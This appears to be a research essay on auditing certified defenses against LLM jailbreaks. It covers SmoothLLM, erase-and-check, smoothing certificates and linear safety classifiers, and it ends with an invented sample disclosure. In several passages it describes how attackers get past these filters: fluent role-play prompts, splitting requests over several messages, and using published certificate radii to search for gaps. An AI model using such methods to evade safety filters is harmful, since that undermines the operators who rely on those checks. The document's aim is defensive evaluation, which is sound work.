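An auditor with access to the source code can often do without statistical tests. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it again with one person added or removed, replacing the output of each noisy step with the recorded one. Everything after a noisy step should be identical in both runs, so any difference shows that private data has bypassed the noise. They also check whether the figures going into each noisy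 step changed by more than the program's assumed limit.

Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, even though they stopped checking each piece of code at its first bug. One library limited extreme values but then did its calculation on the original data. Another added no noise when two settings were equal. A third used the privacy budget twice on the same column but counted it once, so the reported ε could be half the true one. They recommend that developers build on vetted software instead of writing their own.

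An audit that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that does, because audits differ in what they can detect. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a bug that audits missed when they compared attack results with ε and δ directly, but that an audit based on the full curve of detection rates caught. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) similarly reports that an earlier audit method detected a batch-size error like the one in Backpropagation Clipping only when the claimed ε was small.

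Only part of this applies to a certificate. An auditor can refute a certificate by finding an alteration within the radius that changes the majority answer. But an auditor who attacks Llama 3 and finds no such alteration learns little, because the model that breaks Cheng and colleagues' theorem is artificial. Even if every attack with eight altered tokens failed on Llama 3, the claimed radius would still be unproven.

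The first check on a certificate should be to recompute its radius. Anyone can do this in seconds if the operator publishes the number of tokens, the share hidden, the number of copies and the votes for each answer. Checking that the software hides tokens at random, and that the votes came from the model in use, requires access to the code and to that version of the model.

The assumptions behind SmoothLLM's and erase-and-check's guarantees also need checking. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) proposes four steps. The operator writes down what the defense assumes about attacks, works out whether the number of copies could support a certificate at all, looks for harm as well as benefit, and tries at least one attack that spreads a request over several messages. For the second step, at the usual two-sided 95% confidence level, even a unanimous vote of five copies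 cannot show that the true share is above one half, so a certificate needs at least six.

They applied this to six defenses on six open models, using 100 attack prompts from public sources. The prompts were fluent requests, such as role-play scenarios, with no suffix for a defense to disrupt. Erase-and-check assumes that removing the end of a prompt exposes a plainly harmful request. If that were true here, it should catch more attacks as it erases more text. But its failure rate was 13.16% whether it erased 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, almost the same as the 13.33% with no defense. Attack success on Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM.

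The erase-and-check result is good evidence that the assumption fails for such prompts. The rise on Phi-4 is less certain. In the same experiment, the success rate on one DeepSeek model rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check. A filter that only blocks prompts should not be able to cause that, so some of the differences must come from variation between runs or from the set-up. But Mia and colleagues also found that SmoothLLM made models answer harmful requests more often, so the effect on Phi-4 may be real.

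### How a correct certificate can mislead

A certificate with a sound proof can still mislead people. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates in their present form may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that the operator of a live system, who sees only the prompt that arrives, cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has already altered that prompt. A certificate can cover a wrong answer, so a successful attack prompt can have one too.

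This problem can be hard to see in research papers because their test sets come with correct labels, which nobody has in live use. With those labels, a paper can report the share of prompts that the system both classified correctly and certified.

The measure of distance can also be misleading. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour picture equally, a certificate at a distance of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one brightness step on an ordinary screen. For prompts, a certificate with a radius of three replaced tokens gives no protection against a rewording that replaces thirty.

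Cullen and colleagues worry most that an operator who believes a model is proof against attack may see no need for other protections. This is an argument; they have not surveyed operators. The closest evidence comes from privacy research, where Cummings and colleagues found that a short description could convince people that hackers could not get their data, even though the system did not protect against this. Operators know more than the public does, but the word "guaranteed" may mislead them in a similar way.

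Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial guarantee is an improvement on none, but argue that it can do more harm than good if it draws effort away from other defenses. Nobody has measured how often that happens. Since the danger comes from how operators describe certificates, better wording is a more obvious remedy than giving certificates up.

### Who should see a certificate

Cullen and colleagues also want operators to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who can see a certificate's radius knows that no alteration within it will succeed, and can search outside it. If a system returned a radius with every answer, an attacker could change one word at a time and keep the changes that made the radius smaller.

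This advice is mostly compatible with that of privacy researchers, who press organisations to publish ε, δ and their code, if an operator treats the settings separately from the results for a particular prompt. The Census Bureau could safely publish its settings because they did not depend on anyone's answers in 2020. A radius for one prompt depends on the model's votes on that prompt, so it can give an attacker useful information.

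An operator can therefore publish the noise level, the number of copies, the formula and the share of test prompts that received a certificate, and keep the radius of each live prompt private. Outside checkers also need the vote counts for the test prompts, which the operator could share under an agreement or publish for prompts it will not use again. Keeping the method secret would do more harm, because errors would be harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues needed released code to find the noise error, and readers can correct Cheng and colleagues' radii only because the paper prints its proof. Cullen and colleagues themselves ask for open code that outsiders can audit, and cite OpenDP, an open-source privacy project, as a model.

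The advice does not help developers who release a model's weights, because anyone who can run the model can add the noise, count the votes and compute the certificates.

### A certificate without noise

Safeguards that don't use noise can also have formal guarantees. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of safety classifier that many operators use instead of noise. A language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, x. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

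The method draws a box around the lists of numbers produced by known harmful prompts, and asks whether the classifier would block every point in the box. It has to check only one point. A higher sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score is at the corner where each number takes whichever end of its range lowers the sum. If number i has weight wᵢ and runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest sum is

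Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the whole box has a certificate. The calculation is exact and needs no noisy copies.

But the corner may be far from any real prompt. Suppose there are only two numbers and the sum is 2x₁ − x₂. Harmful prompts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both give a sum of 2, which converts to a score of 0.88. The smallest upright box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the box fails although the classifier catches both prompts. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the boxes to fit the data and trying several smaller boxes.

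They tested three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic language, using 10,000 harmful statements to draw the boxes. All three classifiers failed every version of the box test. Some of the failures were real, because some harmful statements had scores as low as 0.002. A box around all the statements must fail if the classifier misses even one of them, so scoring the statements would have shown the same misses.

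Their other test replaces the box with one or more bell curves fitted to the harmful statements, and calculates the share of the fitted distribution above the threshold. The table lists this certified share alongside the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless statements. The balanced threshold trades off misses against false refusals, while the strict one is low enough to catch all 100 harmful statements.

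| Classifier and threshold | Certified share | Harmful statements blocked | Harmless statements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, strict | 100% | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, strict | 98% | 100 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 80% | 100 | 3 |

An operator who chose the highest certified share would pick BERT with the strict threshold, which blocks 59% of harmless statements. Llama 3.1 has a lower certified share but did far better on the test statements. The certified share is also a probability over a fitted curve, and attackers do not draw their prompts from that curve.

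The guarantee covers only the classifier's last step. It does not limit how much an attacker can change the numbers by rewording a prompt, so it has no certified radius. Nobody can work back from a failing corner to the prompt that would produce it. Kezins and colleagues advise operators to treat the results for a deployed classifier as sensitive. The method is useful mainly as a fast test for gaps, and it does not replace noise for an operator who wants a proof about altered prompts.

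### A model disclosure

The errors and misunderstandings above suggest what an operator should disclose about a certificate. Imagine that a university puts a filter in front of its study assistant. The filter handles messages of up to 100 tokens and fills shorter ones with blanks. For each message it makes 1,000 copies, shows a small classifier 10 of the 100 tokens in each, and blocks the message if most copies get the verdict "harmful". All the test results below are invented. The university might tell its staff:

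> This filter checks messages before they reach the study assistant. In our tests it blocked 91 of every 100 harmful messages. For 60 of those 100, we can prove that replacing up to three tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) gives the message less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through on each attempt. We have no proof for the other 40, or for messages that someone has reworded. The filter also blocks about 4 of every 100 harmless messages, and 9 of every 100 harmless messages about chemistry. We recommend keeping your other safeguards switched on.

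A table underneath would give specialists enough detail to check the claim. Its last column shows which fields come from the proposed privacy label or the deployment registry.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration covered | Replacing up to 3 of 100 tokens | Privacy label: unit of protection |
| Inputs covered | 1,200 of 2,000 harmful test messages, all in English | New |
| Probability, and over what | 99.9% confidence in each certificate, over the copies drawn in testing; under 0.1% chance that a live vote fails, over the copies drawn for that message | Privacy label: ε and δ, adapted |
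| Settings | 10 tokens shown, 1,000 copies, at least 870 "harmful" votes for a certificate | Registry: details of the method, adapted |
| Assumptions | Attackers cannot predict which tokens the filter hides; the classifier is the version tested | Registry: whom people have to trust, adapted |
| Attempts | Under 2% chance of success in 20 attempts within the three-token limit; no limit for other attempts | Registry: how losses add up, adapted |
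| False refusals | 4% of 2,000 harmless messages; 9% of those about chemistry | New |
| Who checked it | An outside laboratory recomputed all 1,200 certificates, reviewed the code and tried 500 attacks in November 2026 | New |
| Not covered | Rewording; inserting or deleting tokens; requests split over several messages; harmful text in files or web pages; harmful messages the filter already misses | Registry: figures published without noise, extended |

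A reader can check the main figures. At least one of the three altered tokens appears in 27% of copies, so an attacker can take away at most 27 percentage points of the vote. If the count is 870 out of 1,000, the true share is at least 83%, with 99.9% confidence. The altered message therefore keeps a share of at least 55%, and with that share a vote of 1,000 copies gives the wrong result less than once in a thousand times.

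The rule of 870 votes is stricter than the usual condition for a certificate, which requires a true share just over 77%. As Levine and Feizi point out, the usual condition protects the true majority, not the result of a particular sample. After an attack, a message that started just above 77% could keep barely more than half of the true vote, and a live sample would then let it through almost half the time. An operator who reported only the usual certificate would omit this risk.

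The field for inputs is new because a certificate, unlike an agency's ε, covers only some cases. It also serves as a warning that an attacker can choose one of the 40% of requests without a certificate. False refusals have their own field, with a breakdown by subject, because they burden ordinary users. The field for outside checks is there because participants in the registry study thought that somebody would have to check the entries.

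Nobody has tested this notice on readers. The privacy experiments suggest that people learn mostly what a notice states outright, so this one describes the gaps in plain words. Readers may still remember "we can prove" and forget the 40 messages that follow. To check before publishing, a university could show the notice to staff who do not know the system and ask them whether the filter would stop a reworded request and whether they would still use another safeguard.
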